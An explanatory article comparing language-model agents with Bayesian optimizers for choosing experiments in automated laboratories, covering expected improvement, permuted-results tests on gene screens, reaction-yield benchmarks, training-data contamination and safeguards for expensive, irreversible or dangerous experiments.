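# Language models and conventional optimizers in automated laboratories: who decides which experiment to run

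## How an automated laboratory chooses its next experiment

In an automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. Researchers in chemistry, materials science and biology build these laboratories for problems with far more possible recipes than anyone could test by hand. A campaign is a series of such experiments with one stated goal. The program that picks each experiment has usually been a conventional optimizer, a fixed algorithm that ranks the untested settings by an explicit mathematical rule. Since 2023, researchers have also given the job to language models, which are trained on text and can propose experiments, write code and call software tools. A language model that acts over many steps is called an agent. Optimizers and language models choose experiments in quite different ways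 and make different kinds of mistakes, so a laboratory that uses both has to settle which decisions each one makes and who checks them.

Machines were choosing experiments about twenty years before language models began to do so. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) described a machine, the Robot Scientist, that worked out what yeast genes do by growing mutant strains. Its method of selecting experiments was competitive with human performance, and it cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) reported on a free-roaming robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, with a conventional optimizer choosing every batch. The robot searched a space of ten variables for photocatalysts, materials that use light to release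 hydrogen from water, and found mixtures six times more active than the starting ones. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the language model itself planned the reactions and wrote the code for the robot.

### The loop

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the work of a self-driving laboratory as a cycle. The laboratory represents what is known so far, selects the next experiment, translates the selection into a protocol that machines can execute, executes it, collects and analyses the data, updates the model, and starts again. One of the mobile robot's makers told Lab Online, in *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, that the robot weighs out the solid catalyst, dispenses the liquids, shines light on the samples, measures the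 hydrogen they produce, and uses that measurement to decide what to do next. A robot that works through a fixed list of recipes does most of this too, but it has no loop, because its measurements don't change the list.

The selection step matters because a laboratory cannot run every possible experiment. The settings that a campaign may try make up its search space, and each added choice multiplies the size of that space. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, reproduce an estimate for a protocol built from successive injections. Trying all the options would take hours with one injection and around 10^47 years with 32.

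### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

Bayesian optimization is the usual method for choosing experiments when only a small number can be run. It is also the most widely used method in self-driving laboratories, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025). A surrogate model predicts the results of experiments that have not been run. An acquisition function then scores each prediction, and the laboratory next runs the experiment with the highest score.

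The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every untested setting. The mean is the predicted result, and the standard deviation measures how far off that prediction may be. Both depend on an assumption, expressed by a function called the kernel, about how strongly the results at any two settings vary together. For most kernels, this link weakens with distance. If the first result is noise-free and 10 points above the yield predicted beforehand, the prediction for a neighbouring setting whose correlation with the tested one is r rises by 10r points, and its standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, the prediction rises by 9 points and the standard deviation falls by more than half, while with r = 0.1, the prediction rises by 1 point and the standard deviation barely changes. The same principle applies to further results,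 with matrices in place of single numbers.

The most common acquisition functions include expected improvement. Write m for the predicted mean at some setting, s for the standard deviation, and f for the best result so far. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new result would beat f, where any result below f counts as zero:

EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f)/s

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The Φ term favours settings with a high mean, and the φ term favours settings where the model's prediction is uncertain.

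Suppose the best yield so far is 60% and two settings remain. The model predicts a yield of 62% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It predicts only 55% for setting B, but with a standard deviation of 15 points, because no earlier experiment used a similar setting.

- Setting A: z = 1, so EI = 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.2
- Setting B: z = −0.33, so EI = −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 ≈ 3.8

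The rule picks B, even though A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B only 37%. A is unlikely to beat it by much, whereas B has about one chance in eleven of a yield above 75%. In this way, a conventional optimizer explores as well as exploits by design. The formula accounts only for the yield at setting B, not for anything else that might happen there, so a laboratory that uses it must set limits separately.

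The choice also depends on whether the standard deviation of 15 is accurate. If it were 10, setting B would score about 2.0 and the rule would pick A. Kitchin (2025) explains in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* that if the estimated uncertainty is too large, the experiments never finish, and if it is too small, the campaign can seem to have converged on an answer that is not the best. He gives an example from Claude-Light, a small remote-controlled lamp and light sensor for teaching. He fitted a Gaussian process to the lamp and used it to find settings that would produce a reading of 10,000 in each of three colours. The model's prediction for red had a standard deviation of 84, but ten test measurements all came out between 10,339 and 10,548, at least four standard deviations too high. Daylight and office lamps also reach the sensor, which may explain the gap. Ageing reagents and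 drifting instruments can cause similar problems in a chemistry laboratory.

People also set how much weight the optimizer gives to uncertainty. Another standard acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, scores each setting by m + ks, where the laboratory chooses the constant k. Setting B scores higher when k = 1 (70 to 64), but setting A scores higher when k = 0.5 (63 to 62.5). The optimizer is objective only in the sense that anyone with the same data, kernel and constants would get the same ranking.

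### How a language model makes the same choice

A language model can choose between A and B without computing a mean or a standard deviation. It receives the goal, the permitted settings and the results so far as text, and replies with the next experiment. It can also use prior knowledge from its training. If B, unlike A, uses a solvent that chemists have long known to spoil the catalyst, the language model may reject B for that reason. The Gaussian process can't use that fact unless someone builds it into the kernel, the mean or the search space. The language model may also get the chemistry wrong, and there is then no standard deviation to reveal the error.

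Boiko and colleagues tested this kind of choice as a game in which GPT-4 had up to 20 turns to find the reaction conditions with the highest yield. On each turn it had to comment on the previous result, give a chemical reason for its next choice, and name the conditions in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Each result came from a lookup table of measured yields. The older GPT-3.5 got the JSON format wrong so often that it produced very few data points. Any laboratory that takes its experiments from a language model needs them translated from prose into machine-readable settings.

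Coscientist also acted through code. For two palladium-catalysed reactions, GPT-4 searched the internet for typical conditions, selected reagents from those on the plate, calculated the volumes, and wrote a Python program for a liquid-handling robot. The program failed because it used the wrong command name for the heater. Coscientist then looked up the robot's documentation and corrected the program. The corrected program ran, and both reactions gave their target products. People still moved the plates between machines.

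A language model can write a program that fits a Gaussian process and computes expected improvement, so the two methods can overlap. Researchers have also built hybrids in which a language model and a conventional optimizer both influence the choice of experiment. BORA, for example, switches between the two. Hybrids are attractive because ordinary Bayesian optimization takes in expert knowledge only indirectly, through fixed bounds and hand-designed variables, as Hur and Lee (2026) point out in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*. They propose an agent that suggests promising regions from the literature, ranks them by past results, and removes designs that the equipment cannot carry out. Their proposal has not yet been compared with plain Bayesian optimization.

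### Why the same prompt can give different experiments

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, whereas a Gaussian process with the same data and settings produces the same scores every time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why the replies vary. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and normally uses them to draw the next token at random. If the next word is the name of a solvent, and the model gives toluene a probability of 0.55 and dioxane 0.45, about 45 of 100 runs will continue with dioxane. The model computes the rest of the reply from text that now includes the drawn word, so in those runs the justification, volumes and robot code will all suit dioxane. Whichever solvent is drawn,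 the reply will give no sign that it could have been the other.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Commercial servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the computed scores slightly, which can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. The input may also change between runs if the agent searches the web or reads a database. Hydari and Iqbal note that anyone who fixes the model, the input, the random numbers and the numerical environment can in principle reproduce a run. A laboratory that rents its model from a vendor seldom controls all of these.

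*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much agents' results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs of six agent systems. The success rate from a single pass over the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature zero, and half of the runs had diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. Scientific planning also varies between runs. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the analysis of two physics experiments 30 times from the same document. The average overlap between two plans' proposed physical models was 0.64 for one experiment and 0.84 for the other, where 1 means identical lists. The average overlap between their analysis methods was 0.58 and 0.66, respectively.

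How much variation between runs matters depends on what varies. Coscientist changed its strategy from run to run but never picked a reagent that belonged to the wrong reaction, so its choices remained defensible. Kitchin reports a more worrying case, in which an older model was asked five times for the same quantity from fluid mechanics. Three answers were right, one was ten times too large, and one was a hundred times too large. If the quantity had been a flow rate sent to a pump, the laboratory would have needed something other than the model to catch the error.

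### Five decisions

A campaign involves five decisions, each of which can go to a different party: what the goal is, what the search space and its limits are, which experiment to run next, which commands will make the machines carry it out, and how to interpret odd results, together with when to stop. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to divide these decisions. In its campaign, an agent had to find which of six oxidant systems best turned a simple starting material, p-toluidine, into an azo dye. The plate had 28 wells, with each oxidant tested at four strengths alongside four controls. The agent measured the wells on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules by mass.

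| Decision | Who made it in the oxidant campaign |
|---|---|
| The goal | The agent drafted an objective and a metric from an expert's requirements, and the expert approved them |
| The search space and its limits | The agent proposed the oxidants and strengths, and chemists reviewed them; the expert approved the wells, the instrument method, the injection volume and the number of injections |
| The next experiment | The agent chose which well to measure next and which to repeat, without a sign-off each time |
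| The machine commands | Laboratory software checked each request and operated the instrument, which the agent could not reach directly |
| Odd results and when to stop | The agent flagged failed samples; the expert could stop it at any moment |

Choosing the goal is harder than it looks, as the campaign shows. Two of the oxidant systems, both based on hypochlorite, consumed nearly all of the starting material. But potassium permanganate made far more dye, and the best hypochlorite wells reached only 7% to 8% of its product signal. A chemist might have told the optimizer to maximize consumption of the starting material, and it would then have favored hypochlorite.

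About 20 minutes into the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the agent's limit from 20 injections to 30. The agent could still choose the order of measurements and which to repeat, but it could no longer skip wells. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the agent chose experiments by replaying the recorded measurements with lower limits on the number of injections. The agent reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, and it identified the best condition in every replay that allowed at least eight injections. A random order is easy to beat, and the test covers one plate with one well per condition, but the result does show that the agent's choices reflected some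 information about the chemistry.

A conventional optimizer is least helpful when results are odd. Wells B2 and C4 gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible sample-transfer failures. If the laboratory had passed a yield of zero for these wells to a Gaussian process, the model would also have lowered its predictions for neighbouring settings and steered the campaign away from a region that nobody had tested. A person or an agent has to notice that the zero came from a pipetting error rather than the chemistry. Kitchin also remarks that Bayesian optimization does not fix the number of experiments in advance, so the programmer has to add a stopping rule, such as a budget or a threshold below which the best remaining expected improvement does not justify another run.

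King grades scientific systems on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much people still do. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments and updates its model, while people specify the objective, the available actions and the operational boundaries. At level 4, it also formulates subsidiary questions, while people still control the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. The oxidant campaign is closest to level 3, although its agent chose among samples already on the plate. The scale measures human intervention and deliberately leaves out quality, so a level 5 system could still do trivial or incorrect work.

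### Expensive, irreversible and dangerous experiments

How tight the limits should be depends on the possible consequences of a bad choice, which fall into three kinds that need different safeguards.

An expensive experiment uses up time, money or scarce instrument hours. Hur and Lee give the example of metal 3D printing, where electron microscopy of each new sample is slow, but X-ray measurements combined with the alloy's composition and a phase-diagram calculation can often replace it. Their planned agent would accept the estimate from the quick measurements when its uncertainty is low and order microscopy when it is high. A laboratory can limit expense by setting a budget or by counting cost against an experiment's score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) takes the second approach. Its selection rule adds an experiment's expected usefulness to the information it should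 provide, then subtracts one penalty for cost and another for risk. In the example above, if setting B took an extra day that the laboratory valued at two points of yield, its score would drop from 3.8 to 1.8, below A's 2.2. This is a sensible way to handle expense because a promising enough experiment should be run even if it is expensive.

An irreversible experiment changes something that the laboratory cannot change back. For example, heat or light cures a liquid resin into a solid network, and no later step returns the liquid. If a cure uses up the only batch, no other experiment can be run on that batch, even if the cure took minutes and cost almost nothing. Chen and colleagues list curing and annealing among the steps whose effects are delayed and sometimes irreversible, and they conclude that the program must plan over several steps. Standard expected improvement looks only one step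 ahead, so it does not account for the experiments that a cure would rule out. As safeguards, a laboratory can hold back some of the material, run nondestructive tests first, and require a person to confirm the step. Long processes also need monitoring once they start. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes software that monitors time limits throughout a run, including waiting periods, and triggers a prepared safe abort, though it has not yet been validated on real hardware.

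An experiment can be dangerous even if its chemicals cost only a few dollars. A typical example is a reaction that gives off heat in a sealed vessel. A higher temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases heat faster and raises the temperature further. Beyond some point, the cooling cannot keep up, and the pressure climbs until the vessel vents or bursts. The laboratory may also have no data at the hot end of the temperature range, which makes the standard deviation and the expected improvement large there. Choosing such a setting is unsafe exploration, which means trying an untested setting that may injure people, damage equipment or destroy material.

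Subtracting a penalty for risk is not a sufficient safeguard here. If the laboratory deducted one point for the risk at setting B, B would still score 2.8 and beat A, and a high enough predicted result can outweigh any finite penalty. The risk estimate is also least reliable where nobody has taken measurements. Dangerous settings therefore have to be excluded before the ranking begins, either by a person who sets the boundary or by an optimizer such as SafeOpt, which tries only settings it predicts to be safe. A language model may well recall from its training that a mixture is hazardous, but its warnings can vary between runs, so they cannot serve as the boundary. The laboratory needs a deterministic check, which is ordinary code or hardware that accepts or rejects commands by fixed rules, regardless of the language model's output. Such a check covers only what its rules mention. The software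 in the oxidant campaign checked methods, wells and budgets, but left chemical hazard to the chemists who had reviewed the plate.

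## Tests on recorded experiments: scrambled results and reaction data

If somebody has already run every experiment in a search space, researchers can compare a language model with a conventional optimizer by looking up each result in a table, as Boiko and colleagues did with GPT-4. A whole campaign takes minutes or hours, so researchers can repeat it often enough to average out the variation between runs. These tests measure only how well a program chooses experiments, since equipment can't fail and materials can't run out. The right answer may also have been published already, and a language model could have read it.

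Two such studies from September 2025 seem to contradict each other. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu) reported that language models ignored the results of their own experiments and performed worse than conventional optimizers. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues) reported that the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five of six chemical datasets.

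### The permuted-results test

Gupta and colleagues worked with BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing agent that chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. Biologists run these screens to find the genes that control a trait, such as how much interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the cells produce. A gene is a hit if switching it off changes the trait by more than a set threshold. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 are hits. The agent can test 128 genes in each of five rounds. After every round, its prompt lists the genes tested so far, their scores, and which of them were hits.

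An agent can find hits in two ways. It may know from its training which genes biologists associate with interleukin-2, and name those genes whatever the results are. It may also learn from the results, for instance by testing more ribosome genes after a few of them turn out to be hits. A laboratory that runs experiments in a loop is paying for this kind of learning, but the final number of hits doesn't reveal how the agent found them. The permuted-results test separates the two:

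1. Run the agent normally and count its true hits after five rounds.
2. Run it again, but shuffle the results among the tested genes before the agent reads them. The agent sees the same kind of list, with the same spread of scores, but the scores belong to the wrong genes.
3. Count the true hits of the second run, using the unshuffled data, and compare the two totals.

Suppose the gene WDR5 scored 0.82, a hit, and NANOG scored −0.05. After the shuffle, the prompt may list NANOG's score as 0.82. An agent that learns from results will then spend part of the next round on relatives of NANOG and find fewer hits, while one that relies on prior knowledge will do about as well as before. The shuffle preserves the format of the prompt and the proportion of hits, so neither can explain a difference in performance. Shuffling is harsher than hiding the results, because false results can mislead an agent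 that relies on them.

Gupta and colleagues ran the test on two small open-source models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, and on Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs for Claude, random choice, and two conventional optimizers with the same budget.

| Dataset | Random choice | Claude, true results | Claude, shuffled results | Linear UCB | Gaussian process |
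|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 110 | 139 |
| IFNG | 26 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 98 | 24 |
| Carnevale | 35 | 43.8 | 42 | 51 | 20.4 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 75 | 24.6 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 87 | 33 |

Across the five datasets, Claude found 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Llama found 183 and 195, and Qwen found 139 and 150. The models did better with shuffled results in nine of the fifteen comparisons.

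Random choice finds about 152 hits across the five datasets. Qwen found fewer than that even with true results, so false results had little room to lower its score. Claude's results are the most informative of the three models' because it found 75% more hits than random choice. It kept all of that advantage when it was given false results, so the advantage must have come mostly from prior knowledge.

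The test could still have missed a small benefit from the results. Gupta and colleagues averaged only five runs and gave no confidence intervals. Their Claude agent found 31.6 hits on the Sanchez data, while the agent's developers had reported 60.7. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model had since changed. They also shuffled results only for the gene data, because BioDiscoveryAgent often proposes molecules that are not in the library. The abstract of their conference proceedings version, published that November, mentions only open-source models.

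### Did the results contain anything to learn?

The conventional optimizers in the table show that the scores of 128 genes do help predict the scores of the others. If they didn't, a null result would mean little. Linear UCB, a linear bandit, found more hits than Claude on all five datasets. It predicts a gene's score as a weighted sum of numbers that describe the gene, and adds a bonus for uncertainty, like the upper confidence bound in the previous section. The numbers come from an embedding, a list of coordinates that places similar genes close together.

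On the IL2 dataset, the Gaussian process found more hits than any other method in the table, but on the other four datasets it found fewer than random choice. Gupta and colleagues write that classical methods consistently outperform the agents. On the gene data, this claim fits the linear bandit better than the Gaussian process.

They also ran the linear bandit on embeddings from the language models. The bandit then has no biological information from outside the language model, so it can beat the model only by making better use of the results. With Qwen's embeddings, the bandit beat the Qwen agent on all five datasets. With Llama's, it beat the Llama agent on three and lost narrowly on two. The small models therefore held information about the genes that they failed to combine with the results in their prompts.

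### LLM-guided Nearest Neighbour

Gupta and colleagues then built a hybrid, LLM-guided Nearest Neighbour (LLMNN), in which the language model does less. In each round the model names five genes. Ordinary code looks up their positions in the embedding and fills the batch of 128 with the nearest untested genes, in equal shares around each of the five. The results go back into the prompt, and the model names five new genes. The code also records which genes have been tested, so a batch cannot repeat them.

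A run that Gupta and colleagues print in full shows how the division of labour works. The model began with five genes from different biological pathways, and the first round produced 13 hits. For the second round, it copied the first five names from the list of hits, in order, and skipped WDR5, which had the highest score. One of the copied genes, RPL4, makes part of the ribosome. The new batch contained more than 50 hits, nearly half of them genes for other ribosomal proteins. The model did little with the results beyond copying names from them, but searching around known hits works well when neighbouring genes behave alike.

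With Llama as its language model, LLMNN found 436 hits across the five datasets, compared with 421 for Linear UCB and 183 for the plain Llama agent. LLMNN found the most hits on three datasets and Linear UCB on the two Sanchez datasets. In a version of LLMNN based on Claude 4 Sonnet, replacing the model's centres with random ones reduced the hits on IL2 from 179 to 76, so the model's choice of centres clearly matters. But random centres remove both the model's knowledge of biology and its interpretation of the results, so this comparison doesn't show which of them LLMNN needs. Running LLMNN with shuffled results would have shown which, but Gupta and colleagues report no such run.

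The hybrid did less well on chemistry. In three searches for molecules in the top tenth for a given property, Linear UCB beat every version of LLMNN on ionization energy (283 hits to at most 200) and solubility in water (76 to 75). LLMNN won on the energy of dissolving in water (46 to 39). Gupta and colleagues conclude that "similar molecules have similar properties" is too crude a rule for some chemical problems.

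### Six reaction datasets

MacKnight and colleagues used a smaller and more familiar kind of problem. A chemist who wants to join two molecules chooses from a few dozen catalysts, bases, solvents and other ingredients to find the combination with the highest yield. These choices are categorical, meaning that the options, unlike temperatures, have no natural order. For six reactions, the researchers had a table of measured results for essentially every combination.

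In MacKnight and colleagues' method, LLM-GO (for "language-model-guided optimization"), the model must analyse the trend in the earlier results, state a hypothesis, give its reasons, and recommend the next experiment. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 18 configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model could reason before answering. They compared these with six versions of Bayesian optimization and with random choice. Each method ran 20 campaigns per dataset, and each campaign allowed 20 experiments, chosen one at a time. Each optimizer started from one random experiment and then chose 20 more.

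The table shows the median of the best result per campaign, in per cent. The last two columns give the range from the weakest to the strongest version. The figures for the Chan–Lam reaction are a combined score, explained below.

| Reaction | Distinct settings | Random choice | Bayesian optimization | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki (conversion) | 960 | 100 | 100 | 87–100 |
| Suzuki (yield) | 3,696 | 94 | 90–96 | 93–97 |
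| Reductive amination | 768 | 99 | 73–100 | 97–100 |
| Amide coupling | 648 | 91 | 89–93 | 93–99 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 4,608 | 84 | 75–89 | 81–99 |
| Chan–Lam | 1,920 | 58 | 64–75 | 41–69 |

A program can choose from 648 to 4,608 distinct settings, depending on the dataset, although the abstract gives the range of dataset sizes as 768 to 5,684 experiments. The amide set has 648 settings, from three acids, three amines and 72 sets of conditions. The figure of 5,684 includes repeat measurements of the Chan–Lam reaction, which has only 1,920 distinct settings.

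### Where the language models won and lost

Random choice does remarkably well in this table because 20 random experiments will probably include a good setting unless good settings are rare. If a fraction q of the settings are good, the probability of trying at least one is about 1 − (1 − q)^20, which is 99% for q = 20%, 64% for q = 5% and 18% for q = 1%. Good settings are so common in the Suzuki conversion data that the test cannot separate the methods. Separating them requires data in which good settings are rare.

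The language models have their clearest lead on the Buchwald–Hartwig data. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median yield of 98.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and one configuration of OpenAI's o3 reached 98.0%, compared with 89.4% for the best version of Bayesian optimization. On the amide data, 16 of the 18 language model configurations had a median of 98.8%, while no optimizer got above 93%. MacKnight and colleagues conclude that language models have the advantage in large categorical spaces where fewer than 5% of the settings perform well.

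The language models' advantage comes partly from comparison with weak optimizers. Three of the six optimizers used one-hot encoding, which records only which option was chosen, so two nearly identical solvents look as different as any other pair. On reductive amination, these three versions reached medians of 73% to 76%, far below the 99% that random choice reached, so a large lead over them is little evidence of the language model's ability. The other three versions described each ingredient by up to ten computed molecular properties and reached 99.5% to 100%, level with the language models. On the Buchwald–Hartwig data, the same descriptions hurt performance, and all three versions finished at 75% or 76%, below random choice.

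MacKnight and colleagues point out that a laboratory does not know in advance which description will suit its reaction, and that a language model doesn't need one. But the laboratory still has to choose a model, and that choice is no safer. GPT-5 was among the best on reductive amination, no better than random choice on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, and much worse than random on Chan–Lam. Some models also proposed settings they had already tried, despite instructions in the prompt not to, and each repeat used up one of the 20 experiments. Ordinary code that rejects repeats would prevent this.

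The goal in the Chan–Lam reaction is to make as much as possible of one product and as little as possible of another. MacKnight and colleagues combined the two yields into one score that rewards high yield and selectivity. Three of the optimizers reached 74.9 and a fourth 73.3, while the best language model reached 69.0 and the two GPT-5 models stayed below 45. The optimizers had a purpose-built rule that puts the desired yield first and the unwanted one second. The language models had to weigh the two yields themselves and reconcile about three conflicting measurements for each setting. When the researchers scored each setting by its highest measurement instead of its lowest, several language models did better than the optimizers, which suggests that the models gave too much weight to a single lucky result.

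Several models improved when the prompt included the full paper that the Chan–Lam data came from. MacKnight and colleagues take this as a sign that background reading helps with little-studied chemistry. However, the Chan–Lam paper's title refers to the discovery of optimal conditions for the reaction, so the models may simply have found those conditions in the text.

The researchers also built Iron Mind, a website where people, optimizers and language models can run campaigns on the same data and publish them on a leaderboard. One of the researchers, the chemist Luke Baldwin, recorded his reasoning as he worked through an older set of 96 reactions. His first four experiments used the same base and gave yields of 40% to 60%. He changed the base in the fifth and reached 100%. So far, MacKnight and colleagues have compared language models only with algorithms. They want many more records like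 Baldwin's to see whether the models choose experiments for the reasons that chemists would give.

### Measuring exploration with entropy

To compare search styles, MacKnight and colleagues measured how widely each method spread its choices. For one ingredient with n options, let p be the share of a campaign's experiments that used a given option. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the options. Dividing H by log₂ n puts it on a scale from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (every option equally often). The score of a campaign is the average over all the ingredients.

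Suppose a campaign of eight experiments can use any of four solvents and two bases. It uses the first solvent four times, the second and third twice each, and the fourth never. The solvent shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the entropy is H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 0.75. If all eight experiments use the same base, the entropy for the base is 0, and the campaign's score is the average of 0.75 and 0, or 0.375. Using each base four times would raise the score to 0.875.

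On most datasets the language models had higher entropy than the optimizers, and they often found better settings too. MacKnight and colleagues infer that chemical knowledge lets a model explore widely without wasting experiments. Entropy scores from different datasets are hard to compare, though, because a campaign of 20 experiments cannot score above about 0.70 on an ingredient with 72 options. More importantly, entropy does not take the results into account. A model that worked through a list of textbook conditions without looking at any yields would also score highly. High entropy therefore does not answer the question Gupta and colleagues asked, which was whether a model learns from its experiments.

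### Training-data contamination

Language models are trained on text that includes scientific papers and their data. A model trained on a published table of yields can recall the best setting instead of working it out, and its score on that dataset will overstate what it can do in a laboratory. This problem is called contamination. Most of the six reaction datasets had been public for years. The Buchwald–Hartwig and Suzuki yield data, for example, appeared in *Science* in 2018.

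MacKnight and colleagues argue against contamination by pointing to the amide data, which they consider too recent to be in the training text. The argument has some force but is not conclusive, because the preprint they cite for the data has a 2024 identifier, several of the models came out in mid-2025, and the researchers had no access to the training data. Amide coupling is also one of the most common reactions in medicinal chemistry, so a model could pick reagents that work without having seen this table. That would be useful knowledge rather than contamination, but a high score does not show whether a model used such knowledge or had memorized the table. The language models did badly on the other recent set, the Chan–Lam data published in 2025. The contrast fits the view that the models' performance depends more on familiarity with a type of reaction than on memorization of one table,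 but the Chan–Lam test also had two objectives and conflicting measurements.

The scores on the gene data are evidence against outright memorization. An agent that remembered the published list of 654 hits for IL2 could have filled nearly all of its 640 tests with hits, but Claude found 59. It may still have picked up some of the genes from papers about the screen. Live experiments with unpublished results avoid most of this problem, which is one reason the next two sections cover comparisons in dye mixing and catalysis.

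### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because MacKnight and colleagues never shuffled the results. A model with good prior knowledge of palladium chemistry could name 20 sensible settings in advance and find one with a 98% yield without learning from any of the results. Their data show that language models choose good experiments, but not whether the models would have chosen the same ones without seeing earlier results.

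The results still conflict on whether language models or conventional optimizers do better, partly because the tests were set up differently. In the gene task, the optimizer has 128 results before its second decision and 512 before its last. In the reaction task, it starts with one result and never has more than 20. Having more results should favor methods that learn from data over methods that start with knowledge. The optimizers also started with different information: Linear UCB had an embedding that already grouped related genes, while half of the optimizers in the chemistry study had no information about the ingredients.

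Prior knowledge probably differed as well. Chemists have published a great deal about which ligands and bases suit these reactions, and the list of sensible options is short. For a screen of 18,000 genes, the literature points to only a minority of the hits. Finally, the shuffled runs used models from 2024, while most of those in the chemistry study came out in 2025. The two studies share no task, so they can't show how much the difference in models mattered.

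### Newer models, with and without results

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested recent language models on 20 gene screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. It compared models that saw which genes were hits against models that didn't. Because it hid the results rather than shuffling them, the difference measures the benefit of true results without the harm of false ones. The score is enrichment, the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice.

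Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 4.71 with results and 4.38 without, and GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65. Both models used the results, but kept about nine tenths of their advantage over random choice without them. Two conventional methods that fit a new statistical model to each screen, BioBO and Probability-of-Hit, scored only 2.59 and 2.41. This reverses the ranking that Gupta and colleagues found on the same kind of task, so the difference between genes and chemistry cannot be the whole explanation. Stronger models have more prior knowledge, which seems to account for most of their lead. LLMNN scored 2.39, well below the best language models on their own, so its success with small models may not carry over. The comparison did not include Linear UCB. Although the test screens date from after 2021, the newest models may have been trained on text about them.

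Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, found a much larger effect. An agent that received results made 53.4% more discoveries than a version that relied on its training alone. They ran 800 replicated experiments on images of cells to re-examine the claim that agents are insensitive to results. Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab* explains that the data cover about 8,000 gene knockouts and that software turns each image into thousands of measurements of the cells' size, shape and texture. These measurements are more obscure than interleukin-2, so the agent may have had less prior knowledge and more to gain from each result, though this is a guess. Edwards and colleagues still consider it an open question whether language models reliably adapt to feedback.

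Other tests in 2026 had mixed results, partly because they used the model for different tasks. *FGSS-BO* (2026) applied the shuffle inside a hybrid that searches for good cell-culture conditions. It reports slightly better final results with true feedback and faster early progress with shuffled feedback, but with only six paired runs, both differences could be due to chance. The surrogate model also kept the true results throughout, so the shuffle affected only the hybrid's record of which hypotheses looked promising. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model as an optimizer's supervisor on 36 protein datasets. Repeated feedback gave no detectable advantage over a single recommendation, though the data were too noisy to show that the two were equivalent.

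*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) found more benefit when the language model proposed hypotheses about how a system works, while separate software fitted them to the data and chose the experiments. Numerical feedback on how well earlier hypotheses fitted generally improved the predictions. Language models may be better at explaining a pattern of errors than at picking the next 100 genes from a list of names.

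All these tests judge a model by its final score, so they can miss cases where a model changes its next experiment because of a result but gains nothing from the change. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) instead measures how much a language model's next proposal changes when the researchers alter one item in its prompt. The model's task is to tune the settings of neural networks that solve physics equations. Its proposals responded to feedback, but also to the name of the problem alone. Displaying the name of a different family of equations doubled the learning rate that the model proposed first. A laboratory could run this check on its own agent before a campaign by altering one recorded yield and seeing whether the next recommendation changes.

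*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on computer code and mathematical functions. It finds that language models use prior knowledge well but search poorly without it, and that feedback helps them in familiar domains but can mislead them in unfamiliar ones. This suggests that a laboratory should let the language model choose experiments while data are scarce, then switch to a method that learns from results.

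Edwards and colleagues tested such a handover, with a language model choosing the genes for the first three rounds and a smaller neural network choosing them for the remaining seven. The network had been trained on 1,349 earlier screens to make use of results. With Gemini-3.1-Pro in the opening rounds, the combination scored 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for the network alone. The network's performance rose steadily with the number of past screens used to train it, but few laboratories have close to 1,349.

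## Mixing dyes with a robot: Claude Opus 5 against Bayesian optimization

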